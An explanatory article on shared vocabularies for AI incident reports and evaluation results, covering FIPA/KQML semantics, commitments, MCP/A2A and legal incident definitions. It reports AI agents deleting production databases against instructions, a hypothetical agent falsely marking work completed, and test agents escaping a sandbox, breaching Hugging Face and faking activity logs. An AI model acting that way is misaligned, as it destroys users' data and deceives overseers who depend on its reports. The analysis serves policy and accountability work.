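# Shared machine-readable vocabularies for AI incident reports and evaluation results

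## Incident reports, evaluation results and what a shared vocabulary adds

An AI incident report is a structured account of an event in which an AI system caused harm or could have. An evaluation result is a score from testing a model, together with the settings that produced it. Regulators, researchers and companies rely on both to learn how AI systems behave and fail. But each developer describes its failures and test scores in its own words and file layout, so neither people nor software can reliably combine records from different developers. A shared machine-readable vocabulary is an agreed set of field names, permitted values and definitions that lets software process any record that follows it.

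Two cases show what the records have to capture. In July 2025 a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live production database during a code freeze, after repeated instructions to change nothing. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) lists it among 487 publicly disclosed events involving AI agents. For evaluation results, *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the language model LLaMA 65B, which has published scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on the same multiple-choice exam, MMLU. The gap came from the evaluation harness, the software that runs a benchmark on a model and records the scores, so a record of the score alone leaves out the explanation.

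Incident collections often also include near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not. Wei and Heim (2026) count near misses as incidents in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, but some legal definitions leave most of them out.

### Who files and who reads

The filer is the party that submits a report, and the reader is the party that receives it and acts on it. For incidents, the filer with the most information is usually the company that developed the system or the one that deployed it to customers, and governments increasingly require these companies to file. By Wei and Heim's count, China, the European Union, California and South Korea had adopted reporting mandates specific to general-purpose AI by November 2025. New York has since adopted California's definition of a reportable event in its own law (Sidhu, Scholefield and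 colleagues, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, 2026).

Companies do not detect every incident themselves, so users and outside researchers also file reports. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a state portal where developers and members of the public can both report critical safety incidents in confidence. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) reports that the AI Incident Database, a public collection built largely on news coverage, accepts anonymous submissions. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes tools that agents themselves would use to collect information about incidents and submit reports, along with filters against floods of spurious ones.

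Wei and Heim compare AI incident reporting to reporting on farm pesticides. Farm workers, poison control centres, doctors, laboratories, state governments and several federal agencies each hold some of the information about pesticide harm, and only an extensive reporting network brings it together. If information about AI harms turns out to be scattered in the same way, a shared vocabulary will matter a good deal, because a regulator with reports from forty filers can't manage with the private terms that one company might use for its own failures.

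The readers of these reports are just as varied. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, separates incident reporting, which runs one way from industry to an authority, from information sharing, which runs in several directions among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. Rival developers have an obvious reason to share with each other, since one flaw can affect many models. But *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 reporting systems and found little evidence that AI developers pass reports on to competitors.

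Software also reads the reports. Longpre and colleagues built a web form that produces reports in JSON-LD. JSON is a plain-text format of named fields and values, and JSON-LD adds links from those fields to published definitions. When a report names a model as the affected system, a program adds that model's developer to the distribution list, along with the relevant security teams, coordinators and incident databases. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether this increases the number of reports or speeds up repairs. Under the coding instructions in *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, the coder receives every record and article on one incident and must return a single JSON object with a word-for-word quotation supporting each label. A program can check whether each quotation appears in the material, and a label is void if its quotation does not.

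Evaluation results come either from the model's own developer (first-party) or from someone independent of it (third-party). They appear in papers, leaderboards and log files, and Batzner and colleagues count 31 different formats. In *EIO-Agents*, Bousetouane (2026) observes that a company may decide whether to deploy an agent based on a dashboard showing 92 or a panel of AI judges calling the agent unsafe. Bousetouane is affiliated with a vendor, ProofAgent.ai, and proposes his own standard, but the observation applies to any tool.

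### Two examples to carry forward

In this invented example, a clinic uses an AI agent to manage its client list. Developer A makes the language model, and Developer B makes the agent that runs on it. At 9 a.m. on 3 March, the clinic asks the agent to merge duplicate entries, but the agent deletes the client records instead. Staff restore all of them from a backup at 3 p.m. Both developers write up the event.

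| | Developer A (model) | Developer B (agent) |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of event | Near miss | Incident |
| Harm | None; staff recovered every record | Clinic without its records for six hours; eleven missed appointments |
| Cause | Agent had permission to delete and asked for no confirmation | Model issued a command that nobody had requested |
| End | 3 March, when staff restored the records | 12 March, when an update added a confirmation step |

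Every entry in the table is true. Developer A uses "harm" to mean permanent loss, and Developer B uses it to mean disruption. Each developer also cites the contributing cause that lies in the other's product.

Real incidents also leave room for different reports. On 24 April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, with one call to its cloud provider, Railway (Live Science, *'I violated every principle I was given'*). *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* (Jacobs, 2026) contains material for two quite different reports. According to the explanation the agent generated afterwards, the deletion happened because it guessed, without checking, that the command would affect only a test environment. The founder, Jer Crane, put more emphasis on Railway,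 whose interface let a single call delete live data and backups together without confirmation. PocketOS's newest usable backup was three months old, which left it worse off than the invented clinic.

Some of this disagreement has nothing to do with vocabulary. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Predictable Paths* that incidents arise from interactions between people and agents, so there may be no single true account of what happened. Shared terms would not make Developers A and B agree about the cause, but they would let a reader see that the two disagree, which is hard to tell when they also use different words for everything else.

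The running example for evaluation results is a score of 0.31, taken from Batzner and colleagues. This score is good on a toxicity measure, where higher scores mean more abusive output, but poor on a coding measure such as pass@1, the share of programming problems that a model solves at the first attempt. A reader cannot tell from the number alone whether the result is good or poor.

### Same format, same fields, same meaning

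Two filers can use the same file format but different fields, or the same fields but give the values different meanings.

A shared format lets one program open both records. Suppose Developers A and B both save their write-ups as JSON. A's file has fields named `event_kind` and `resolved_at`, while B's has `severity`, `customer_impact` and `closed`. The program can open both files but cannot combine them, because it has no way to tell that `resolved_at` and `closed` mean the same thing. It may not even detect that the files describe the same event. This makes combining records laborious in practice. Kumar and colleagues began with 602 candidate records and merged away 115 duplicates, and a curator had to review every proposed link between records.

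Incident forms differ as much in the information they collect as in the names they give it. The forms that Longpre and colleagues compared range from 7 fields, on one of OpenAI's, to 53, on that of MITRE ATLAS, a knowledge base of attacks on AI systems. Developers told them that a useful report needs the model's version, how the user accessed it and the user's location, yet most forms collect only the model's name. A converter that renames fields cannot supply the missing details.

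Agreement on fields means that both records contain the same kinds of information, but A and B may still interpret a field differently. Suppose they adopt a common form with an `end_date` field, and A enters 3 March while B enters 12 March. A program that computes the event's duration would find six hours in one report and nine days in the other. Sidhu and colleagues point out a similar ambiguity in the European Commission's reporting template, which asks for an end date without formally defining it, so a filer could give the day someone fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. Their own template asks for the date when the system returned to normal functioning, and whether that date is known, estimated or unknown. This is a clear improvement, though the clinic's case would still be somewhat ambiguous, since one could argue that the agent was functioning normally by noon.

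Evaluation records have the same gap. A `score` of 0.31 can be a good result in one file and a bad one in another. Even naming the measure may not remove the ambiguity, because tools compute perplexity, a standard gauge of how well a model predicts text, in ways that give different numbers for the same model.

The two filers still need to agree on meaning, so that they give the same value to the same facts. According to Bousetouane, this agreement can be missing because one label has two meanings or because two labels describe one behaviour. The clinic event is an example of the second case. If A and B both accepted that six hours without records counts as harm, both would have to write "incident".

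Filers can also agree on meaning while using different formats, which is a much easier problem. If A sent a typed letter and B a JSON file, but both used the same definitions, the remaining work would be clerical. Batzner and colleagues already have converters that automatically translate the output of three widely used harnesses. Differences in meaning are harder to resolve automatically, because the information needed is often in neither file.

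### Schema, controlled vocabulary, ontology

Designers of shared records have three main instruments, each stricter than the one before.

A schema specifies which fields a record has, their data types, and which are required. For the clinic, a schema might require `event_type` as text, `start` and `end` as dates with times, and `records_deleted` as a whole number, and leave `cause` optional. A program that checks records against this schema would reject an `end` of "around lunchtime". It would accept both developers' reports. It would also accept 0.31 for both the toxicity test and the coding test, since 0.31 is a valid number.

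A controlled vocabulary is a fixed list of permitted values for a field, each with a definition. The AI Incident Database has none for its harmed-parties field. Richards, Benn and Zilka note that submitters write their own tags from their reading of the articles. One submitter might enter "patients" and another "clinic clients", and a program would count two groups. Kumar and colleagues allow four values for how an event became known: an attack or attempt seen in the wild, a safety failure that no adversary triggered, a responsible disclosure, or a research demonstration. A separate true-or-false field records whether a real party suffered a real consequence. The clinic event would be a safety failure, and six hours without records would very probably make the second field true. For the score of 0.31, two values are enough, "lower is better" and "higher is better", and Batzner and colleagues'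 schema records which one applies to each measure.

A definition in such a list is ambiguous if its terms are ambiguous. If the list defines "near miss" as "an event that could have caused harm but did not" without defining "harm", Developer A can honestly apply the term to the clinic.

An ontology goes further. It is a vocabulary whose terms and relations are defined in logic, so that a program can draw inferences from them. Three rules would cover the clinic:

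- Loss of access to one's own records is a kind of harm.
- An event that causes harm is an incident.
- No event is both an incident and a near miss.

Suppose Developer A reports that the clinic had no access to its records from nine until three, and labels the event a near miss. A program can use the rules to infer that the event caused harm and was therefore an incident, and so detect that A's label contradicts A's own facts. The program can also rank scores, placing 0.31 ahead of 0.40 for toxicity, where the rules define lower as better, and behind 0.40 for coding, where higher is better. Bousetouane's ontology for testing agents has similar rules. Under one of them, a malicious message from a user can show that an attack took place but can never prove that the agent obeyed.

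People have to decide beforehand whether loss of access should count as harm. The logic then applies their decision to every record in the same way.

### Meaning the same thing and telling the truth

Suppose Developers A and B share a format, a set of fields and every definition, including the rule about loss of access. Developer A could still falsely report that staff restored the records before the clinic noticed anything. The report would pass the schema check, "near miss" would follow from the stated facts, and the ontology would yield no contradiction. Developer A could hide nearly as much by leaving the duration blank, if that field is optional. Similarly, a developer might run a coding test ten times and report only the best score on a form that has room for only one number.

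What filers report depends heavily on what they stand to lose. Under the California statute, whose text appears on Counsel Stack, an incident report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain statement of what happened, and whether internal use of a model was involved. The reasons and the statement are free text in which the filer characterises its own failure. Wei and Heim observe that reporting systems seldom manage both to teach lessons and to hold companies to account, because the two aims call for opposing designs. A company that expects a fine from the agency receiving its reports will disclose little under a voluntary scheme, even if the definitions are sharper.

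Testing whether parties mean the same thing by a term requires different evidence from testing whether they use it truthfully. Researchers can test shared meaning by asking several people with no stake in the answer to label the same event, then comparing their labels. They can test truthfulness only when the filer stands to gain or lose from the answer and someone else can check the facts.

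## What the theory of agent communication languages established

Researchers distinguished shared formats from shared meanings long before companies filed AI incident reports. In the early 1990s, several American laboratories designed agent communication languages, which are formal languages for messages between programs, so that their programs could exchange knowledge. Later researchers defined exactly what it means for one program to inform another of something. Critics then pointed out that an outsider generally can't check whether a program meets the definition, which matters for any report that its filer might slant.

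### Three separate agreements

The US defence research agency DARPA and other funders sponsored the Knowledge Sharing Effort because developers of knowledge-based systems (programs that reason from stored facts and rules) kept building each store of knowledge from scratch. Neches, Fikes and colleagues (1991), in *Enabling Technology for Knowledge Sharing*, proposed assembling such systems from reusable components instead. For this to work, programs had to agree on three things:

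- The communicative act is the label for what a message does, such as inform, request or refuse. Older texts call it a performative. The Effort's Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML) supplied these labels.
- The content language is the formal language for the substance of the message. The Effort's candidate was the Knowledge Interchange Format (KIF), an extended form of predicate logic, the standard notation for statements about "all" and "some" things.
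- The ontology defines the terms that appear in the content.

A program can change one of these and keep the others. A 1992 progress report by Patil, Fikes and colleagues, in *The DARPA Knowledge Sharing Effort*, gives the example of a query for the location of Los Angeles airport. The message has the label `ask`, a KIF expression for the longitude and latitude, and the name of a geography ontology. The sender could write the same question in Prolog, a logic programming language, and keep the label and the ontology.

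KQML used slightly different layers. A message wrapper held the content, the act, and the names of the content language and ontology. A communication wrapper around it added the sender, the recipient and an identifier. Software could therefore deliver a message without being able to read its content. An incident exchange could route a confidential report the same way.

KIF was meant as a common intermediate language. If forty AI developers each wanted to read the others' records directly, they would need 1,560 translators, one for each direction between each pair. With an intermediate language they would need 80, one into it and one out of it for each developer. Translating into KIF went fairly smoothly in early trials. Patil and colleagues reported that translating out of it is intractable in general, because KIF can express one statement in many equivalent ways and a translator will recognise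 only some of them. A program that looks for "the clinic lost access" may miss "it is not the case that the clinic had access". They expected incomplete techniques, with help from a human user, to work in most situations.

Ontologies were more contentious. Patil and colleagues wanted each definition to combine text for people with logical constraints that software could enforce. At a meeting in March 1991, the researchers disagreed about whether it was too early to standardise ontologies, and they settled on small experiments between groups that already had something to share. They also decided that a common ontology need not contain the terms a program uses only internally. AI developers should likewise be able to keep their private names for failures as long as their reports use the shared ones.

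### The clinic's report as a FIPA message

The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a non-profit body of companies and universities, turned these ideas into a standard. *FIPA 97 specification* (Chiariglione, 1997) announced the approval of a first version that October. The mature standard (FIPA, 2002) lists thirteen message fields, of which only the communicative act is compulsory.

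Suppose that Developer B, which made the agent that deleted the clinic's client records, reports the event to a national incident authority. Its message could look like this:

```
(inform
  :sender (agent-identifier :name developer-b)
  :receiver (set (agent-identifier :name incident-authority))
  :content
    "((and
        (deleted agent-7 client-records)
        (lost-access clinic-1 client-records
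          20260303T090000000 20260303T150000000)))"
  :language fipa-sl
  :ontology ai-incidents
  :conversation-id developer-b-0412
  :reply-with report-1
  :reply-by 20260320T170000000)
```

| Field | Function |
|---|---|
| `inform` | The communicative act: Developer B states that the content is true |
| `:sender` | The party making the statement, which may omit this field to stay anonymous |
| `:receiver` | One or more parties that the sender wants to believe the content |
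| `:content` | The statement: agent 7 deleted the records, and the clinic had no access from 9 a.m. to 3 p.m. on 3 March |
| `:language` | The content language, here FIPA's own Semantic Language (SL) |
| `:ontology` | The source of the definitions of `deleted` and `lost-access` |
| `:conversation-id` | A globally unique identifier that links the report to later messages about it |
| `:reply-with` | A tag for the authority to quote in its answer |
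| `:reply-by` | The latest time at which Developer B would like an answer |

The message omits four optional fields: an alternative reply address, the encoding of the content, the tag of any earlier message it answers, and the interaction protocol, which is a fixed pattern of messages such as a request followed by an agreement or a refusal.

Developer B could also omit the ontology, which FIPA allows when everyone in a community already understands the terms. But FIPA specifies no way to infer a missing value and does not guarantee that programs omitting fields will interoperate. Without the ontology, the authority's software could still parse `lost-access`, but it could not determine whether a clinic with a read-only copy of its records counts as having lost access.

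FIPA's *Content Languages Specifications* (2001) listed four content languages, including SL and KIF. SL's distinguishing feature is its set of built-in operators for belief, uncertainty, intention and action. *Review of Content Languages Suitable for Agent-Agent Communication* (Botelho, Willmott and colleagues, 2002) compared five candidates for a European research project and found that KIF has no standard support for these. In SL, Developer B can state that the model issued an unrequested command, or only that Developer B believes it did. This would be useful in an incident report, where the stated cause is often the filer's opinion.

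SL is less useful for stating the cause itself. An agent uses FIPA's `failure` act to report that it tried to do something and did not succeed, and it adds a statement as the reason. The formal definition requires only that the reason be true, not that it caused the failure. Developers A and B could each send a correct `failure` message about the merge, one citing the agent's permissions and the other citing the model's command, and the two messages would be logically consistent.

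### What it means to inform

In its companion library of 22 communicative acts, FIPA (2002) gives each act a precondition and an intended effect. For `inform`, with sender *i*, receiver *j* and statement φ, they are:

```
precondition:     B_i φ  ∧  ¬B_i (Bif_j φ ∨ Uif_j φ)
intended effect:  B_j φ
```

`B_i φ` means that *i* believes φ. `Bif_j φ` means that *j* believes either φ or its opposite. `Uif_j φ` means that *j* is unsure but thinks one of the two is more likely. The precondition therefore requires that the sender believe the statement and not believe that the receiver already has a view on it, firm or tentative. The sender does not have to find out what the receiver thinks. The intended effect is that the receiver comes to believe the statement.

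The second part of the precondition distinguishes similar acts. If Developer B thinks the authority has heard a rumour of the deletion and finds it likely, the correct act is `confirm`. If it thinks the authority believes that the clinic never lost access, the correct act is `disconfirm`, applied to that belief. This condition makes sense for agents that plan their messages to save effort, but it suits legal filings badly, because a company must report an event even if the authority has already read about it in the news. A reporting standard could drop the condition with little loss.

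The first part, that the sender believes the statement, carries most of the weight. When the authority receives Developer B's message, the theory lets it reason as follows:

1. Developer B has performed an `inform` with the content φ.
2. An agent can perform `inform` only if it believes the content, so Developer B believes φ.
3. If Developer B's beliefs about its own incidents are reliable, φ is true.

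FIPA leaves the third step to the receiver, which decides whether to adopt the belief based on its trust in the sender's sincerity and reliability. The second step, however, is a general rule of the theory that entitles an observer to assume that the lasting preconditions of an act held. Strictly speaking, a sender that disbelieves its own statement has not performed an `inform`, but has sent a message with the wrong label.

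FIPA acknowledged this gap in a footnote, which says that an agent might not want to be sincere, for instance to protect confidential information, and places such cases outside the scope of the specification. For incident reports and evaluation results, those cases matter most. The standard does let an agent honestly decline to reveal whether something is true by sending a `refuse` message, which a reader can tell apart from both a "no" and a blank.

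KQML's closest equivalent to `inform` is `tell`, which requires less. Labrou and Finin's *Semantics and Conversations for an Agent Communication Language* proposes that a `tell` is complete once the receiver knows that the sender believes the content, even if the receiver does not believe it. This seems a better model for a regulator, who can record that Developer B reports a six-hour outage and reserve judgement on whether it lasted six hours. Under the paper's rules for brokers, when a broker forwards another agent's answer, the receiver cannot conclude that the broker believes it, and the broker may leave out the original sender's name. An incident database that republishes other people's accounts is in much the same position as the broker.

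The sincerity precondition also covers only what the sender states. Suppose the developer that reports only the best of ten runs on a coding benchmark got scores between 0.22 and 0.31. When it informs a reader that the model scored 0.31, it fully satisfies the precondition, because the statement is true and the developer believes it.

The content language, SL, can help here because it has different expressions for "any", "all" and "the one" thing that fits a description. If a reader asks for *any* score, 0.31 is an acceptable answer. A reply to a request for *all* the scores equates the full set with a list, so a reply that lists only 0.31 is false if there were other scores. A results form with a single box for the score in effect asks for any score. Asking for all of them would not force the developer to be honest, but a developer who left some out would be making a false statement, which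 an auditor could disprove with the run logs.

### Why nobody outside can check

It is trivial to test whether a message has the right syntax. In *Verifiable Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, Wooldridge (1998) also asked for meaning to be defined so that an independent observer could determine whether a program follows the definition. The observer receives a program and a communication language, and must decide whether the program respects the language's definitions whenever it communicates. For `inform`, the observer must establish that the program believes each statement it sends. But FIPA and KQML define belief in an abstract logic, and there is no general way to tell which states of an ordinary program count as beliefs.

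*On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication* (Vieira, Moreira and colleagues, 2007) illustrates this with old software inside a wrapper that translates its output into KQML or FIPA messages. Nothing defines when the old software believes anything, so nobody can prove that its messages are sincere. Developer B's reporting agent could well be software of this kind, such as a script that copies entries from a ticket system into the `:content` field. An agent built on a language model raises the same problem, since it has no list of beliefs for an inspector to check.

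Vieira and colleagues defined belief for a single programming language, AgentSpeak, whose programs keep an explicit list of the statements they treat as true. This let them specify exactly how a message changes the receiving program's list. They acknowledge that, formally, the result holds only for AgentSpeak agents. Huget and Wooldridge (2004) took a different approach. They used model checking, which automatically verifies whether a system with a finite number of states satisfies a logical specification, on agents written in a language that lets the designer spell out the conditions for each communicative act.

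Both answers require examining the program itself, so they suit a developer testing its own agents better than a regulator who sees only the messages. They also test whether the agent reports what it believes, not whether the company is honest. If an employee falsely enters "no loss of access" into the agent's list of beliefs, the agent will report it and the proof of conformance will still succeed.

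### Statements as public commitments

Singh (1998) argued for shifting attention from the representations inside agents to the social interaction between them. In the approach that grew out of this, the meaning of a message is the set of commitments it creates, where a commitment is an obligation from one party to another that both can see. Whether the sender believes the content no longer matters, because an observer can compare what the sender committed to with what happened.

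Researchers usually write a commitment with four parts: the party that owes, the party to which it owes, a condition that triggers the obligation, and what the first party must then bring about or guarantee. Developer B's report could create two of them:

```
C(developer-b, incident-authority,
    always,
    clinic-1 had no access from 09:00 to 15:00 on 3 March, and no longer)

C(developer-b, incident-authority,
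    the authority requests the access logs,
    developer-b delivers them within 10 days)
```

Suppose an auditor examines the clinic's server and finds that staff could not log in until 5:40 p.m. The first commitment is then broken, and the auditor does not have to show what anyone at Developer B believed. If the logs are missing, the auditor may be unable to determine how long the outage lasted, but the second commitment is still broken on the eleventh day after the request. The second commitment is more useful in practice because a missed deadline is much easier to establish than a false account.

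The wording of a commitment can easily reintroduce private beliefs by accident. If Developer B commits to correcting the report within five days of *learning* that it was wrong, the auditor would have to find out when Developer B learned it. A better trigger is a public or recorded event, such as a complaint from the clinic or an entry in Developer B's own ticket system that contradicts the report.

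An evaluation result can take the same form. The developer that reported 0.31 on the coding benchmark could commit that if a reader reruns the benchmark on the named model version, with the named evaluation harness and settings, the score will fall between 0.29 and 0.33. If most of the developer's ten runs came out near 0.25, a rerun will probably break this commitment, even though the original message passed FIPA's test of sincerity. The condition has to include the harness because otherwise a gap like the one between LLaMA 65B's two MMLU scores would look like a breach.

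Commitments also have drawbacks. An honest mistake breaks one as surely as a lie does, so a filer has reason to commit to as little as possible, and a regulator who wants detail may need to treat prompt corrections leniently. A company that files nothing has no commitments to break unless the law has already imposed one. The approach also depends heavily on shared definitions. If the clinic had a read-only copy from noon and the ontology doesn't say whether that counts as access, Developer B and the auditor can agree on every log entry and still dispute whether the commitment is broken.

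### Why few companies used these languages

The strongest evidence about adoption concerns SL. Botelho and colleagues rated five languages on what each could express, what tools existed for it and how well different groups would receive it. The table compares SL with ebXML, a framework for transactions between businesses.

| | SL | ebXML |
|---|---|---|
| Can express "not" | Yes | No |
| Can express "if X, then Y" | Yes | No |
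| Can express what an agent believes | Yes | No |
| Editing tools | None | In development |
| Difficulty for industry (1 easy, 5 hard) | 3 | 1 |
| Expected preference in industry (1 low, 3 high) | 1 | 3 |

The ratings are the reviewers' own judgements, and some of the reviewers were building SL tools. Even so, they wrote that only the FIPA community used SL and that this community did not particularly like it. They knew of no commercially supported software that could reason with SL, so a company that wrote its reports in SL would have gained little over using a plain form. The project nevertheless chose SL, KIF or both, because it needed to express complicated conditions. Most companies had simpler needs, and ebXML used concepts they already knew.

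The formal definitions also had little effect in the software that adopted FIPA's messages. According to the *Jade Semantics Add-on Programmer's guide*, JADE, a toolkit for building FIPA agents, took no explicit account of what the messages meant. The add-on did, for example by blocking an `inform` whose content was an action rather than a statement. Without it, programmers could use `inform` as a label and ignore its formal definition.

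FIPA itself warned developers that relying on the language's definitions alone to control an agent's messages, without a fixed interaction protocol, was "an extremely ambitious undertaking". Researchers were partly responsible for the neglect of practical matters. Labrou, Finin and Peng complained that the debate had focused on questions of meaning at the expense of other issues that mattered for building robust systems. In *Internalising Interaction Protocols as First-Class Programming Elements in Multi Agent Systems*, Lillis (2012) was still developing tools to help programmers manage conversations between agents, well over a decade after KQML.

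None of this work measured why companies stayed away, so any explanation is partly guesswork. The most likely one is that each company would have had to do all the work of writing formal content itself, while the benefit depended on others doing the same. Parts of the design lasted. Thomas Gruber, who co-wrote the article by Neches and colleagues, later said that its layers survived, somewhat damaged, in the Semantic Web, the project to publish web data with machine-readable definitions. Longpre and colleagues' web form produces incident reports in JSON-LD, a format that comes from that project.

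### What current protocols fix

Protocols for agents built on language models started over from a practical problem. *Coral Protocol* (Georgio, Forder and colleagues, 2025) describes the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in late 2024, as a way to connect many AI systems to many tools without a custom connector for each pair. The same argument was made for KIF, but MCP standardises how an agent calls a tool and lets the tool's owner define the meaning of what the agent sends.

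Under MCP, a tool or data source runs as a server, and the agent's application connects to it as a client. The client can list the server's tools and call one by name. Each tool has a plain-language description and a schema for its inputs. An incident authority could offer a tool called `file_incident_report` with the inputs `event_type`, `start`, `end` and `description`, and any agent with an MCP client could then file a report. If the authority's schema limits `event_type` to "incident" and "near miss", software can reject any other value. But the authority, not MCP, would supply those two values and their definitions.

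Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), released in 2025, covers messages between agents. An agent publishes a card that lists its skills, and it accepts tasks that move through a fixed set of states, such as working, completed and failed. Each message is marked as coming from the client or the agent doing the work, and contains text, files or structured data. The standards body Ecma International published its Natural Language Interaction Protocol (NLIP) standards in December 2025. They define a common envelope for messages between agents, or between people and agents, and label each piece of content by type, such as text, structured data or location.

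| | FIPA | MCP | A2A | NLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communicative act | 22 acts with formal definitions | Set requests, such as listing or calling tools | Sender's role and state of the task | No counterpart to FIPA's list |
| Content | SL or another formal language | Inputs that follow each tool's schema; results often in text | Text, files or structured data | Text and other labelled types |
| Definitions of terms | Ontology named in the message | Up to each server | Up to the agents | Up to the parties |

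The three protocols differ in purpose, so they do not compete on every point. Georgio and colleagues, who were promoting a protocol of their own, judged in August 2025 that no existing framework for connecting agents had become a universal standard. All three protocols lack a definition of harm, which matters more for shared reporting than their differences. Developer B could send its account of the deleted records intact through any of them, and Developer A could still call the same event a near miss.

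Free text causes fewer problems now than it did in 1992, because a language model can read "the clinic was locked out until mid-afternoon" and fill in a form from it. A language model can also translate between two developers' terms, though its translations need separate tests for errors. It cannot recover information that the filer left out, such as the number of benchmark runs behind a score of 0.31.

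The verification problem has also returned in practice. When an A2A agent marks a task as completed, the protocol specifies how that status is spelled and where it falls in the sequence of states, but it doesn't check that the work was done. In the clinic's case, the agent could have deleted the client records, marked the merge as completed, and still sent a valid message.

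## Published vocabularies for AI incidents

Users of protocols such as MCP and A2A decide for themselves what counts as an incident. Wei and Heim found no agreed definition as of July 2025, and the main published definitions still differ. The intergovernmental Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) wrote one that countries can adopt voluntarily. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its partner body, the IEC, are drafting another as standard 25870. The European Union and California have each put one into law.

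### Four definitions

| | Term | What the event must involve | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Incident | Harm to health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violation of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights; harm to property, communities or the environment | Separate term: "hazard" |
| ISO/IEC 25870 draft | AI system incident | Any harm, actual or possible | Included |
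| EU AI Act | Serious incident | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; infringement of EU obligations protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | Left out |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Death or injury after someone gets at a model's weights or its developer loses control of it; harm from a catastrophic risk; or a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | Only the deception case |

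Sidhu and colleagues quote the OECD, EU and Californian wording in full. The ISO wording comes from the draft's project editor, Garris, in *Role of ISO/IEC 25870*.

The OECD calls an event that caused harm an incident and one that could plausibly cause harm a hazard. Both have a "serious" grade. The highest category is the disaster, which disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope.

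The ISO draft uses one word for both, although it grew out of the OECD's work. In spring 2025 the OECD asked the responsible ISO/IEC committee to turn its reporting framework into an international standard. BSI, the British standards body, already noted on its page about that proposal, *Common reporting framework for AI incidents*, that the framework did not exclude incidents without harm.

The EU definition requires three of its four outcomes to be serious. The exception is the third outcome listed, an infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights, so a minor infringement meets the definition as worded.

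California's definition depends on "catastrophic risk". According to the explainer *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, this is a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve help with weapons of mass destruction, crimes that a model commits autonomously, or loss of control. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, notes that the act uses the same definition but gives developers 72 hours to report, compared with 15 days in California. An earlier version of the New York law would have required 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

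### The deleted records under each definition

When the clinic lost its client records for six hours, the model's developer (Developer A) called it a near miss and the agent's developer (Developer B) called it an incident.

The OECD's definition favours B but doesn't settle the argument. The agent deprived the clinic of its property for six hours, and the definition sets no minimum duration. A missed appointment could also have harmed a patient's health, and the OECD's reporting form lists healthcare as critical infrastructure. A could reply that a complete restoration leaves the property unharmed and that one clinic is not infrastructure. If A is right, the event is a hazard, so the two developers would still disagree, but A would call the event a "hazard" instead of a "near miss".

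Under the ISO draft, A and B would both have to write "incident", because deleting a clinic's records can result in harm whether or not it did. They would then agree on the label, but it wouldn't show whether anyone was harmed. Readers would have to look for that in the fields that describe the harm, which A and B would probably fill in differently.

A lawyer could argue that the event was a serious incident under the rights clause of the EU definition, although it looks too small to qualify, since nobody died and staff reversed the damage the same day. EU law treats the protection of personal data as a fundamental right, and losing patients' records, even for six hours, may breach the duty to keep them secure. Developer B would still owe no report under Article 73 of the Act, which covers only "high-risk" AI systems and so probably excludes software for managing a client list.

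None of California's four cases applies. The deception case would not apply even if the agent had falsely marked the merge as completed, because that would have misled the clinic, not the model's developer, and had no bearing on catastrophic risk.

### The Hugging Face breach

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

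This is an incident under the ISO draft and very probably under the OECD's definition too. Both cover systems that are still in testing. The OECD's definition includes the "development" of an AI system, and a note in the ISO draft allows for harm at any point in the system's life cycle. To meet the OECD's definition, the intrusion would need to count as harm to property or a violation of protected rights. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that it was still unclear whether the agents had taken customers' data.

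California officials reached the opposite conclusion. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) said that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Three of the four cases clearly do not fit, because they require death, injury or catastrophic harm.

The deception case comes closer to being reportable. Mission Local, citing an independent report by METR, wrote that the agents faked parts of their own activity logs, which resembles the statute's description of a model that deceives its developer to subvert monitoring. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the wording quoted by Sidhu and colleagues excludes only evaluations "designed to elicit this behaviour", and OpenAI had designed its test to measure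 hacking, not deception. The developer would still have to conclude that the faked logs demonstrated a materially increased risk of a catastrophe on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion. That condition probably keeps the breach below the threshold, though much depends on the judgement of the company that would have to file.

In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models (those "with systemic risk") to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief by Zaheed Kara, notes that OpenAI notified EU authorities of the breach. According to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, officials said OpenAI, and Anthropic in a similar case, had informed them before the incidents became public.

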